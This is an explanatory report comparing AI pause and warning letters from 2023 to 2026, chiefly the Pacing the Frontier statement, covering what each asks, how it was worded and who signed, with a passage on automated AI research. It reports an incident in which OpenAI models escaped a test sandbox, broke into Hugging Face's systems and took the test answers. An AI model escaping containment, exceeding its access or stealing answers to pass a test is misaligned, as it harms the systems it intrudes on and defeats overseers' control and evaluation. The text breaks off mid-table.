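# The 2026 Pacing the Frontier Statement Compared with Earlier AI Pause and Warning Letters

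## The four letters and the situation each one addressed

Since 2023, people who study or build artificial intelligence (AI) have used open letters to ask companies and governments to slow the technology, supervise it, or prepare to do either. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable systems improve, without necessarily stopping them. This report compares the statement with three earlier letters: the pause letter of March 2023, the extinction statement of May 2023, and the right-to-warn letter of June 2024.

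All four letters concern frontier AI companies, or labs, which train the most capable AI models of their time. In 2026 the usual list is OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google and Meta, but the category has no sharp boundary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted every signer of the pacing statement as an employee of a company building frontier models, including those at venture-backed startups such as Thinking Machines and Inherent Laboratories.

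| Letter | Date | Publisher or organiser | Length | Request in one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | March 22, 2023 | Future of Life Institute | about 590 words | All AI labs should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. |
| Extinction statement | May 30, 2023 | Center for AI Safety | 22 words | The world should rank the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. |
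| Right-to-warn letter | June 4, 2024 | A group of current and former lab employees | about 530 words | AI companies should let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation. |
| Pacing statement | July 28, 2026 | Organisers not public | about 160 words | The US government should support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. |

### 2023: GPT-4 and the next training run

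The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found, has long pressed for regulation of AI. Its page for the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated March 22, but Fortune (2023) covered the letter on March 29. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer AI systems* also gives March 29 as the date when Bengio, Mila's founder, signed. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi mentioned that the letter may have come out slightly earlier than its organisers intended, and that worries about fake signatures delayed the list of signatories. OpenAI had released GPT-4 on March 14, eight days before the earlier date and fifteen days before the later one.

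GPT-4 was a chatbot that could answer questions, draft prose and write a little code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, programmers at that stage used chatbots to generate short snippets, which they copied into their own editors. Within two weeks of the release, OpenAI had added plug-ins that connected the model to other software. An outside group had checked GPT-4 for signs of catastrophic danger. Zvi considered that check a dress rehearsal and saw little chance that even the next model would threaten human existence.

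The signers' worries match that moment. They asked about machine-made propaganda, job losses, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and losing control of civilisation. They wanted to halt the next, larger training run. Two days after the news broke, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) stressed that other AI research and products already on the market could carry on. Zvi objected that the letter conflated two problems, disruption and extinction, that need very different remedies. He also thought its drafters had done so on purpose, since a pause in training was the one available step that would help with both.

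The extinction statement came two months later, when the technology had barely changed, and kept only the gravest worry. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published the single sentence with a preamble more than twice its length. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the organisers' explanation in the preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short text might help. O'Brien, reporting for the Associated Press, tied the alarm to the new generation of chatbots. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, compared the moment to the years before the atomic bomb and argued that it was not too early to set up institutions. The statement does not describe how AI would cause extinction or how to prevent it.

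### 2024: what employees could not disclose

The letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* arose from a dispute about secrecy. Its signers published it on its own website, without an institute's backing. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* identified Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, as one of the organisers.

The signers' first demand concerned non-disparagement agreements, contract terms that forbid current or former employees to criticise the company. A month earlier, Vox had reported on the agreements that OpenAI staff had to sign, and the company had said it would remove some of the harsher language. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's team for controlling AI far more capable than people, had also left that spring. As VentureBeat noted, the company had just announced both a new safety committee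 and the start of training on its next frontier model.

Models had improved since GPT-4, though not enormously by later standards. Anthropic's best model of March 2024 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. The signers listed loss of control over autonomous AI among their concerns, along with inequality and misinformation, but their complaint did not depend on how capable AI was. They argued that companies held information about risk that outsiders could not see, and that the few people who could disclose it had signed contracts against doing so. Time summarized the accompanying allegation as putting financial gain first while avoiding oversight.

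### Automated AI research and recursive self-improvement

By 2026 the main stated worry was something none of the earlier letters had mentioned: AI that does the work of building AI.

Anthropic divides that work into engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). Automated AI research means that AI systems do these jobs in place of people. It can lead to recursive self-improvement, a loop in which each model is better at the work than the last and so helps the company build the next one sooner.

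The term causes confusion because people use it for different degrees of automation in AI development. Anthropic reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote in June 2026 that this had not happened yet. Journalists often use it for AI taking over meaningful parts of the work, which had clearly begun by then. The pacing statement avoids the term and says only that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research".

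The signers said it was hard to predict how much faster progress would go. The speedup depends heavily on how much of the work AI leaves to people. Suppose AI does four-fifths of the work ten times faster, and people do the remaining fifth at the old speed. The whole job then takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the old time, so progress is about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than five times as fast. This limit is called Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it. Once Claude was writing most of the code, human review became the bottleneck. People fear that AI could take over the last fifth too.

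The idea is older than any of the letters. The pause letter's footnotes cite Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which discusses it at length. In 2023, however, it was still a concern about the future, because a chatbot that produces snippets does not speed up a research lab very much. According to Anthropic, which draws on measurements by the independent evaluator METR, the length of task its models could finish rose from four minutes in March 2024 to about an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that, a 180-fold increase in two years. METR counts a length as within reach when the model succeeds half the time. A system that can work alone for 12 hours can do an afternoon of a researcher's work, which raises a different concern from a flood of propaganda.

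### April to July 2026

Three company disclosures led up to the pacing statement. On April 7 Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, this prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for new models. In the first weeks of a programme to use Mythos defensively, the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, faster than anyone could patch them.

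The June 4 publication bears most directly on the statement. In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic set out internal evidence that Claude was speeding up the company's own research:

- Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged as of May 2026, against a low single-digit share before February 2025.
- Asked to make a small training program run faster, the best model of May 2025 managed about a threefold speed-up. By April 2026 Mythos managed about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.
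- On an open problem in AI safety, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between a floor and a ceiling in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, for roughly $18,000 of computing, although the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Favaro and Clark themselves acknowledged that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that people still chose the safety problem and wrote the scoring rules.

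The most telling caveat is in a footnote. Anthropic examined 129 moments when a researcher was about to go down a wrong path, and found that Mythos proposed a better next step 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already good, the models proposed a better one only about 20% of the time. So as of that spring, Claude was very strong at carrying out research but clearly weaker at choosing its direction. It is fair to call this "close to automating AI research" if that weaker skill improves as the rest did, and Favaro and Clark openly said they did not know whether it would.

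They also argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Anthropic expected to use that option if its rivals did the same and everyone could verify that the others were keeping to the agreed limits. Somebody would also have to settle what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. The headline on Nolan's article described Anthropic as urging a global pause, which is a stronger position than wanting the option of one. Coverage of the July statement repeats this mistake, which is probably the most common one in reading letters of this kind.

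The Council on Foreign Relations judged the June paper arguably more important than the event that overshadowed it in the news, a Commerce Department order cutting off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's two newest models. By July, therefore, the labs were already dealing with a government willing to intervene, though not very predictably.

On July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident that most people outside the industry heard about. During an internal evaluation, its models had left an isolated test environment, reached the open internet and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they took the answers to the test they were being given. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. OpenAI later reported that the models had also got into four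 accounts on other services, and it cut off its researchers' access to the unreleased model.

The pacing statement came out a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but it does not mention the incident, and the two concern different dangers. The break-in is evidence about whether people can control AI models, since OpenAI's interpretation was that the models had fixed on a narrow goal and gone to extreme lengths to reach it. The statement is about the speed of AI development. David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs the nonprofit Evitable, connected them in an interview for Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta...* (2026). He guessed that many signers felt a general unease with several causes, and argued that it would be insane to hand AI research over to systems that nobody can reliably steer. That connection seems right, because the incident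 made the fear more vivid but did not show that AI research was about to accelerate out of control.

### Who organised the pacing statement

Neither the statement's website, which lists signers and their comments, nor press coverage names an organiser. Bloomberg first reported that the text was circulating, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and Business Report said employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were passing it around. One OpenAI signer, who posts as roon, joked that "PTF people" had preferred his pseudonym to his real name on the list. The remark, quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, suggests that some group was managing the signatures.

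OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters the day after the pacing statement was published that his side had helped with the wording. Axios first reported this as help from OpenAI, but a few days later its article *AI's manifesto war* (2026) attributed it to OpenAI researchers. The difference matters because a text shaped by management would partly be the company's position with staff names attached, rather than only the researchers' own view. Readers can look up the history and aims of the publishers of the pause letter and the extinction statement, but outsiders cannot yet do that for the pacing statement.

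### Checks for a letter of this kind

Once the date, the organiser and the circumstances are clear, a reader can test any such letter in this order:

1. Find the sentence that contains the request. Who has to act, and what would count as having done it?
2. Count the signers against the number of people who could have signed, and read the reasons they gave.
3. Compare what the heads of the companies signed or said with what their companies did.
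4. Test the central argument. For the pacing statement, that is the claim that competition keeps any one company from slowing down alone.
5. Look at what companies and governments did afterwards, first for the letters of 2023 and 2024 and then for that of 2026, and ask of each step whether it would have happened without the letter.

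## What each letter asks for, and of whom

Most open letters describe their concerns for about a page and make a request in a sentence or two. Only the request can be granted or refused, and six questions help to make sense of it: who has to act, what they have to do, what triggers the duty, how long it lasts, how an outsider could tell whether they had done it, and what happens if they refuse. Drafters often leave some of these questions unanswered on purpose, but later disputes about a letter tend to start there.

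The comparison should also include a fifth text, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on October 22, 2025, nine months before the pacing statement. It calls for a prohibition on building AI that outperforms everyone at nearly everything, which is the strongest demand in the series.

| Text | Who has to act | What they have to do | Trigger | Duration | How to check | On refusal |
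|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (2023) | All AI labs, with governments as a fallback | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | None; start immediately | At least six months | "Public and verifiable", no method given | Governments impose a moratorium |
| Extinction statement (2023) | Nobody named | Nothing specific; the sentence ranks a risk | None | Open-ended | No test | Nothing stated |
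| Right-to-warn letter (2024) | AI companies | Commit to four principles on criticism and disclosure | None, except that publishing confidential information comes after other channels fail | Permanent | Read the contracts; test the anonymous channel | Staff keep their freedom to go public |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Nobody named; governments by implication | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | None; start now by implication | Until two conditions hold | No test | Nothing stated |
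| Pacing statement (2026) | The US government | Support an international effort to develop tools for pacing | None for building the tools; open for using them | Open-ended | No test | Nothing stated |

### The pause letter and the GPT-4 threshold

The pause letter comes closest to answering all six questions. The Future of Life Institute and its co-signers wanted the pause of at least six months to include "all key actors", and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly. None of the other four texts calls on a second party to act if the first refuses. The letter does not specify which governments would act, though, or what law they would use.

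"Pause Giant AI Experiments" proposed that labs and independent experts use the six-month pause to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts and strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, developers would work with policymakers on new regulators, the tracking of large computing clusters, watermarking, auditing, liability for harm, public funding for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political upheaval.

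"Pause Giant AI Experiments" asks for a pause of "at least" six months, but it also asks that AI systems be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". It is hard to see how anyone could have met that standard by September 2023, when the six months would have ended. In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute conceded that the governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and hoped that the pause would help to gather political will. "At least" leaves room for an extension, but nobody had the job of granting one. A lab could therefore read the letter as a request for a six-month delay, while a signer could read it as a request to stop until somebody had shown the next model to be safe.

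The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" caused even more difficulty. The institute's FAQ raises the objection that nobody knows what the phrase means, and answers that most researchers accept the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for power. A pause could therefore apply to runs above some threshold. This is a sensible fix because a lab knows before training how much computation it plans to use, but learns how capable the model is only afterward.

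But the letter contains no threshold, and rival labs could not work one out from GPT-4, because OpenAI's technical report on the model, which the letter cites in a footnote, left out both its size and its training computation. Training computation also becomes a less reliable proxy for ability as methods improve. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. Six months into the pause, a lab could match GPT-4 with about 71% of the original computation (1 divided by the square root of 2), and a training run using slightly less computation than GPT-4's would produce a clearly better model. The FAQ also refers at one point to models "larger than GPT-4", which introduces a third measure, since a model's size can change independently of its training computation and ability.

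Even with an agreed threshold, the pause would have restricted some labs more than others. A company behind OpenAI could have kept training models up to GPT-4's level. OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4 and connecting it to other software, because the institute expressly excluded existing products from the pause. Many people expected at the time that labs would need more than six months to prepare for their next big run, and any lab that did could have complied without changing its plans. To verify a pause, outsiders would have needed a view into the labs' computing clusters, and the letter listed the tracking of such clusters among the things still to be built.

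### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, at the other extreme, asks nobody in particular to do anything. Its signers declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A government could agree with either comparison and still do almost anything, or nothing, because governments handle those two dangers very differently. They have treaties and inspectors for nuclear weapons, while for pandemics they have disease surveillance and often little funding between outbreaks.

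According to the preamble, the sentence is instead meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take the worst risks seriously. A belief is common knowledge in a group when its members share it, know that the others share it, and know that the others know. A researcher who fears extinction but expects colleagues to laugh will keep quiet, and a public list of names removes that reason for silence. On this view, the statement achieved its purpose once the names were published. The preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence* uses the same phrase. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, also used it in 2026 to explain why he had signed the pacing statement.

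The demands that many readers would associate with the May 2023 sentence came from the material around it. For example, the Center for AI Safety's press release included Hendrycks's call for new institutions and an appeal for the level of effort that the world had put into nuclear risk. The signers did not sign either of these. Readers can easily mistake a publisher's views for those of the signers, and the same risk applies to the pause letter, whose FAQ opens with a disclaimer that its answers do not necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

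### Four principles for companies

The signers of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* addressed the companies directly and asked each one to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism of it over risk, and will not punish such criticism by blocking a "vested economic benefit", for instance shares that an employee has already earned.
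2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators, and with an independent organisation that has the relevant expertise.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff take their concerns to those same bodies or to the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risk after other processes have failed.

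The fourth principle depends partly on the second. The signers accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel exists, employees should use it first, but until then employees remain free to go to the public. A company that never builds the channel therefore loses the argument that an employee should have complained internally. This is the only one of the five texts whose signers could themselves bring about the consequence of refusal. Doing so would take courage, because a company that had not adopted the principles could still sue for breach of contract.

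People could dispute who decides whether a channel is adequate or whether other processes have failed. The third and fourth principles can also conflict. A test result showing that a model can help with a cyberattack might be both a trade secret, which the third principle protects, and confidential information about risk, which the fourth allows an employee to publish as a last resort. Still, these demands are far easier to check than anything in the other letters, because they concern facts such as whether a contract contains a non-disparagement clause and whether a departing researcher keeps their shares.

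The signers asked for private commitments because they thought the law would not help. Ordinary whistleblower protection covers people who report illegal activity, and much of what worried the signers was legal. Lists of AI warnings tend to group the letter with calls for a pause, which is misleading because none of its four principles would slow AI development.

### The 2025 call for a prohibition

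In October 2025, signers of a one-sentence statement from the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in. The pause proposed in the Institute's 2023 letter would have expired unless somebody extended it, but this prohibition would last until both conditions were met, so the burden of proof falls on the people who want to build superintelligence.

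The statement does not specify how to measure either condition or who would judge whether it had been met. It leaves open how many experts could dissent before there was no consensus, and whether 55% in a poll would count as strong buy-in. It is also unclear what the ban would cover. The statement's preamble defines superintelligence as systems that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), the institute's press release for the launch (now dated later than the event), sets the threshold at "most" cognitive tasks. A system might meet the press release's definition years before it met the preamble's. The word "development" is ambiguous too, because companies train a succession of models rather than a single one called superintelligence. A prohibition might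 cover every model trained by a company that has announced superintelligence as its goal, or only the final training run that achieves it.

Signers of the statement disagreed about what they had asked for. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, said in the press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signer, writing in Asia Times, contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023 and called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. The second reading fits the text better, because the text calls for a prohibition and Russell was describing the conditions for lifting it.

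The signatories were a broader group than those of any earlier letter. Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed alongside Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The signatories also included Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the actor Stephen Fry and five Nobel laureates. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) led with the Duke and Duchess of Sussex.

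Counts of the statement's signers vary by date and source. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800 on the first day. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter later reported more than 50,000. The statement's own site has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters gives 134,015. Those last two counts are undated, so the higher one may simply be more recent.

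The institute published a US poll on the same day, in which 64% wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the unregulated status quo. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, announced that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The 64% figure matches the statement, but the 95% seems to be everyone except the 5%, which would include people who merely want some rules or have no opinion.

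The Future of Life Institute, which is outside the labs, first asked for a six-month pause and later for an open-ended ban. Nine months after that, people inside the labs asked for tools in the pacing statement. The requests therefore did not simply soften from 2023 to 2026. The pacing statement has a remarkable list of signers for its subject, but its demand is not the most radical so far.

### What the pacing statement requests

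*Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace the whole frontier. The signers present this as building on existing work to monitor the release of frontier models. They give their reasons in the first two of the statement's three short paragraphs. They write that a good outcome from AI is not guaranteed, that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of capabilities outrunning human understanding and control. They add that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone and the tools for pacing the whole frontier do not exist.

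Labs that agreed to the pause letter would have halted any training run that passed GPT-4. The pacing statement is addressed to the US government, which might respond by funding research on verification (ways for one party to check that another is keeping to an agreed limit) or opening talks with other governments. That would not by itself slow the companies down. Slowing them would take a further decision, and the signers do not specify who would make it or on what grounds.

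The request for "support" is also easy to satisfy. A large research programme with treaty talks would count, but arguably so would a small grant and a supportive speech. The signers set no date or budget, and they ask nothing of their own employers, although Schulman wrote beside his signature that he would like the labs to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved.

The target of the pacing also changes between paragraphs, from "frontier-wide progress" in the second to "automated AI development" in the third. A limit that applied only to AI systems that do AI research would still let a company train ever larger models as fast as its human staff could, while a limit on the whole frontier would cover that work too.

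Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an American policy think tank, objected on practical grounds that the signers do not specify what form an intervention would take and offer lawmakers no conclusive evidence about the risks or the speed of progress. Zvi Mowshowitz accepted both points but thought it would have been a serious mistake to include either in the letter.

Fist and his colleague Saif Khan then identified three unstated claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that an option to pace is a good way to deal with those risks. Fist and Khan added the word "fully"; the signers wrote only of "automating AI research". The difference matters a good deal because any work still done by humans limits how much the research speeds up.

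Fist and Khan also sketched what a usable version would need. Someone would first have to specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. There would then need to be incentives to move people and computing power out of those activities, partly into spreading useful AI through the economy and partly into research that would make further automation safer. They left hard questions open, including whether to limit the speed of research or particular capabilities, and how long policymakers would have to decide.

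They grouped their recommendations for the government under seven goals, with 23 policy ideas, a level of detail that the signers' one sentence leaves out. One goal is to extend the American lead in AI so that the United States has more time to manage the risks. That goal is hard to reconcile with an international effort, since Washington would be asking its rivals to help create a way to slow AI development while trying to pull further ahead of them.

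### The dispute over the wording

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), went through the statement clause by clause and found it decent "by the standards of 2024" but too soft. Zvi, who endorsed the statement, published the critique with replies, and the two agreed on more than the tone suggests.

Soares and Zvi both found the opening the weakest part. Soares argued that saying a better future is "not guaranteed" is a strange way to report that experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He said engineers with the same disagreement about a bridge would close it. Zvi called this the softest sentence in the text. Soares wrote "Solid!" about the statement's point that research could accelerate beyond control.

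They disagreed about "To realize AI's potential", the phrase that introduces the need to buy time. Soares objected that it treats AI as a good thing that needs a little extra care, when its potential includes killing everyone. Zvi found this too harsh, though he would have liked the phrase to specify the potential upside. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who signed the statement, made much the same complaint as Soares. In a comment in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Thomas put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%, and thought avoiding mass death was a more pressing reason to slow down than any benefit.

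Soares's sharpest criticism was of the phrase "address emerging risks", which he suspected means different things to the public and to signers. A member of the public thinks of present-day models that break out of a test environment and hack a company. A signer may mean future systems that hide their tracks, improve themselves and displace humanity. Zvi replied that the phrase was deliberately as ambiguous as possible, and that this was the right choice. Soares also dismissed "security measures" and "oversight" as useless against a machine that is rapidly improving itself. Zvi considered them necessary but not sufficient, and thought that getting people to agree on necessary steps was a reasonable place to begin.

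Soares proposed replacing the whole clause with a statement that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He saw no reason to avoid the word "stop", since "may" already hedged the sentence. Zvi preferred this wording but defended the published version, because "stop" would have lost the statement many signatures. They also disagreed about the reference to existing monitoring of model releases. Soares saw it as a pretence that the companies had the situation under control, while Zvi saw it as a pitch to the White House, which is more likely to extend an existing policy than to adopt a new one.

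Zvi says that vagueness won signatures. Nobody can measure the effect, because there is no public record of a blunter draft that people refused to sign, but the signers' own comments support him. One OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, signed but said "I'm not in favor of stopping". Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, signed because the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. No sentence with "stop" in it would have suited both. As a result, readers can learn very little from their signatures about what either would accept once the tools exist.

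### "Pace" or "pause"

Zvi credited the drafters with two separate moves. They asked for preparation and left action for later, and they wrote "pace" where earlier campaigns had written "pause". The 2026 statement is not a call to slow down now, because it asks only for tools. If it had said "pause", the signers would have been asking for tools to pause with, and no lab would have had to stop. The word "pace" bears on how the tools might later be used. Replacing "pause" with "pace" in the 2023 letter would have made its demand unclear, because a lab asked to "pace" its training for six months would not know what to do.

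Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, explained that later use with a car. In his analogy, a pause means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means keeping the brakes working and not adding a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles per hour, at least until the driver can switch the engine off. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that most of the signers he knew had the same idea of a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate".

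Suppose today's rate of progress is 1 and automated research would raise it to 10. Holding the rate at 3 would be pacing in Ball's sense. That is 70% lower than it would otherwise have been, but still three times today's rate. A pause would bring the rate to 0. People can argue about a "slowdown" for a long time without noticing that one of them means less progress than now and the other means less acceleration than expected.

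Ball's reading is plausible, and it fits the statement's second paragraph, where "that acceleration" is what nobody will slow alone. But the text does not require it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival depends on coordinating "to slow down the race", and Carroll's indefinite ban would set the rate at 0. Anthropic's comment to CNN described tools to pace development, "including the ability to slow it". Any tool that could hold every lab to a rate of 3 could probably also hold them to 0, which may be why people who want a pause and people who reject one could both sign.

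A call to pace AI development is less precise than a call to pause it. A pause is fairly easy to define for an inspector, since a large training run is either under way or not. Setting a pace requires a unit of progress, a figure in that unit, and someone to measure it, and the Pacing the Frontier statement specifies none of these. The 2023 pause letter at least tried to provide a measure by using GPT-4 as its threshold, though GPT-4 was a poor one.

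People use "pacing" and "pausing" to mean different policies. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes a November 30 essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a signer of the July statement, argued for pacing and called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, want to pause AI research and development first, as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown.

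### How the headlines read it

Soares worried that mild wording would lull the public. Press reports mostly overstated what the signers had asked for. WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026) presented the request for tools as a request for a slowdown. Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) did the same, and another version of its headline said the signers wanted governments to "decelerate" the industry, quoting a word that does not appear in the statement.

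The Pacing the Frontier statement asks for an international effort to develop tools, but even careful people can mistake this for a call to slow AI down. The CNN report that ABC7 ran as *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) describes the request correctly in its second sentence. Its first sentence, however, says that staff are urging the government to slow AI so that safety measures can catch up, which the signatories did not ask for.

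Other outlets got it right. The Next Web wrote that the letter "is not a call to stop" and cited NBC News for the point that it asks nobody to slow down now. Fortune (2026) accurately described a request for help in building the tools to slow AI "if it ever becomes necessary", but its photo caption left out the tools and said AI leaders were calling on the government "to help pace AI development". Axios wrote of a framework "capable of throttling" AI. That keeps the idea of a capacity held in reserve but makes it sound too finished, since the letter asks for help to start developing it.

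The confusion was understandable, because some signers did want a slowdown and said so in their personal comments. On the day of publication, Sam Altman told an interviewer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". By September, a headline about a call to slow down could be accurate. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported an essay in which Amodei called on AI companies to slow their rollout of more powerful tools. This was a new demand from one signer, and it does not change what the others signed in July.

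The misreading also spread to politics. In August, in a letter that Zvi reproduced, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, pause AI development. He told them that their own top scientists had called for "a pause button". That is half right, since the signers of the July statement did want a mechanism that does not yet exist, but Sanders used their request to argue for an immediate pause. He added that the Senate would act if the companies did not.

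## Who signed, in what numbers and for what reasons

Organisers decide who may sign a letter, and the people they reach decide whether to sign. To judge a list of signatures, a reader needs to know who could sign, how the organisers checked identities, what share of the eligible people signed, and how senior the signers were. These facts matter much more than the total. More than 30,000 people signed the pause letter and 13 signed the right-to-warn letter, but the difference in totals is a poor measure of their relative support.

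| Letter | Who could sign | Identity check | Signers | Share of the eligible group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | Anyone, through a web form | Weak at first, tighter after false names appeared | More than 1,800 by March 31, 2023; later more than 30,000 | No meaningful group |
| Extinction statement | Experts and public figures whom the organisers judged notable enough | Email confirmation or personal contact | More than 300 at launch | Unknown |
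| Right-to-warn letter | Current and former lab employees | No published method | 13, of whom 6 anonymous | Very small |
| Pacing statement | Employees of frontier AI companies | No published method | 1,134 at launch, of whom 267 anonymous; 1,324 by August 2, 2026 | About 4% at the three largest sources of signers |

### Who got onto the first three lists

In the weeks before the pause letter was published, the Future of Life Institute personally asked hundreds of researchers and industry figures to sign it, according to *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023). The institute also put a form on its website that anyone could fill in to sign.

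The signature form let false names onto the list before the letter was officially released. Sam Altman and Bill Gates appeared at the top while the story was still under press embargo. Altman's name was especially odd, because he would have been calling on his own company to stop training its next model. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's vice-president, told Pirate Wires that both signatures were fake, and that the institute had removed them and tightened its vetting. The rapper Ja Rule was also listed by mistake. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* cited The Guardian for two more false names: Xi Jinping, whose entry misspelled the name of his country, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, who said on Twitter that he did not support the letter.

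The letter had more than 1,800 signatures by March 31, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The five false names were less than 0.3% of that total, but the real error rate could have been higher. All five belonged to famous people, whose names readers check first, and a false entry for an unknown software engineer would probably have gone unnoticed.

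On a page for one of its open letters, the Future of Life Institute describes two levels of signature checks. Every published signature goes through email confirmation, spam and duplicate filters, and staff review. A signature counts as "verified" only if the institute has also been in direct contact with the signer or found a public declaration by them. The difference matters because email confirmation shows only that somebody controls an address.

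The number of signatories is also uncertain. Struckman and Kupiec report more than 50,000 within two months, but the published list has only about 30,000 names. The larger figure probably includes submissions that the institute had not vetted.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published only the names of signers who met a certain standard, because it expected this to give the statement more authority. It asked signers to confirm a work email address, and said it verified them by email confirmation or personal contact. CIO Dive counted more than 300 signers at launch, none from Amazon or Hugging Face.

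The Center for AI Safety labels each person on its list as an AI scientist or as another notable figure. Of the first 50 names, 29 are AI scientists and 21 are other notable figures, including a congressman, a climate scientist and a constitutional lawyer. Altman and Gates are both listed, and this time their signatures are genuine. A list like this is good evidence that prominent people hold a view, but it cannot show how common the view is among AI researchers, because the organisers chose whom to publish and did not report how many people they had asked or turned away.

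The right-to-warn letter had 13 signers, 11 of them from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind:

| Employer | Current, named | Current, anonymous | Former, named | Former, anonymous |
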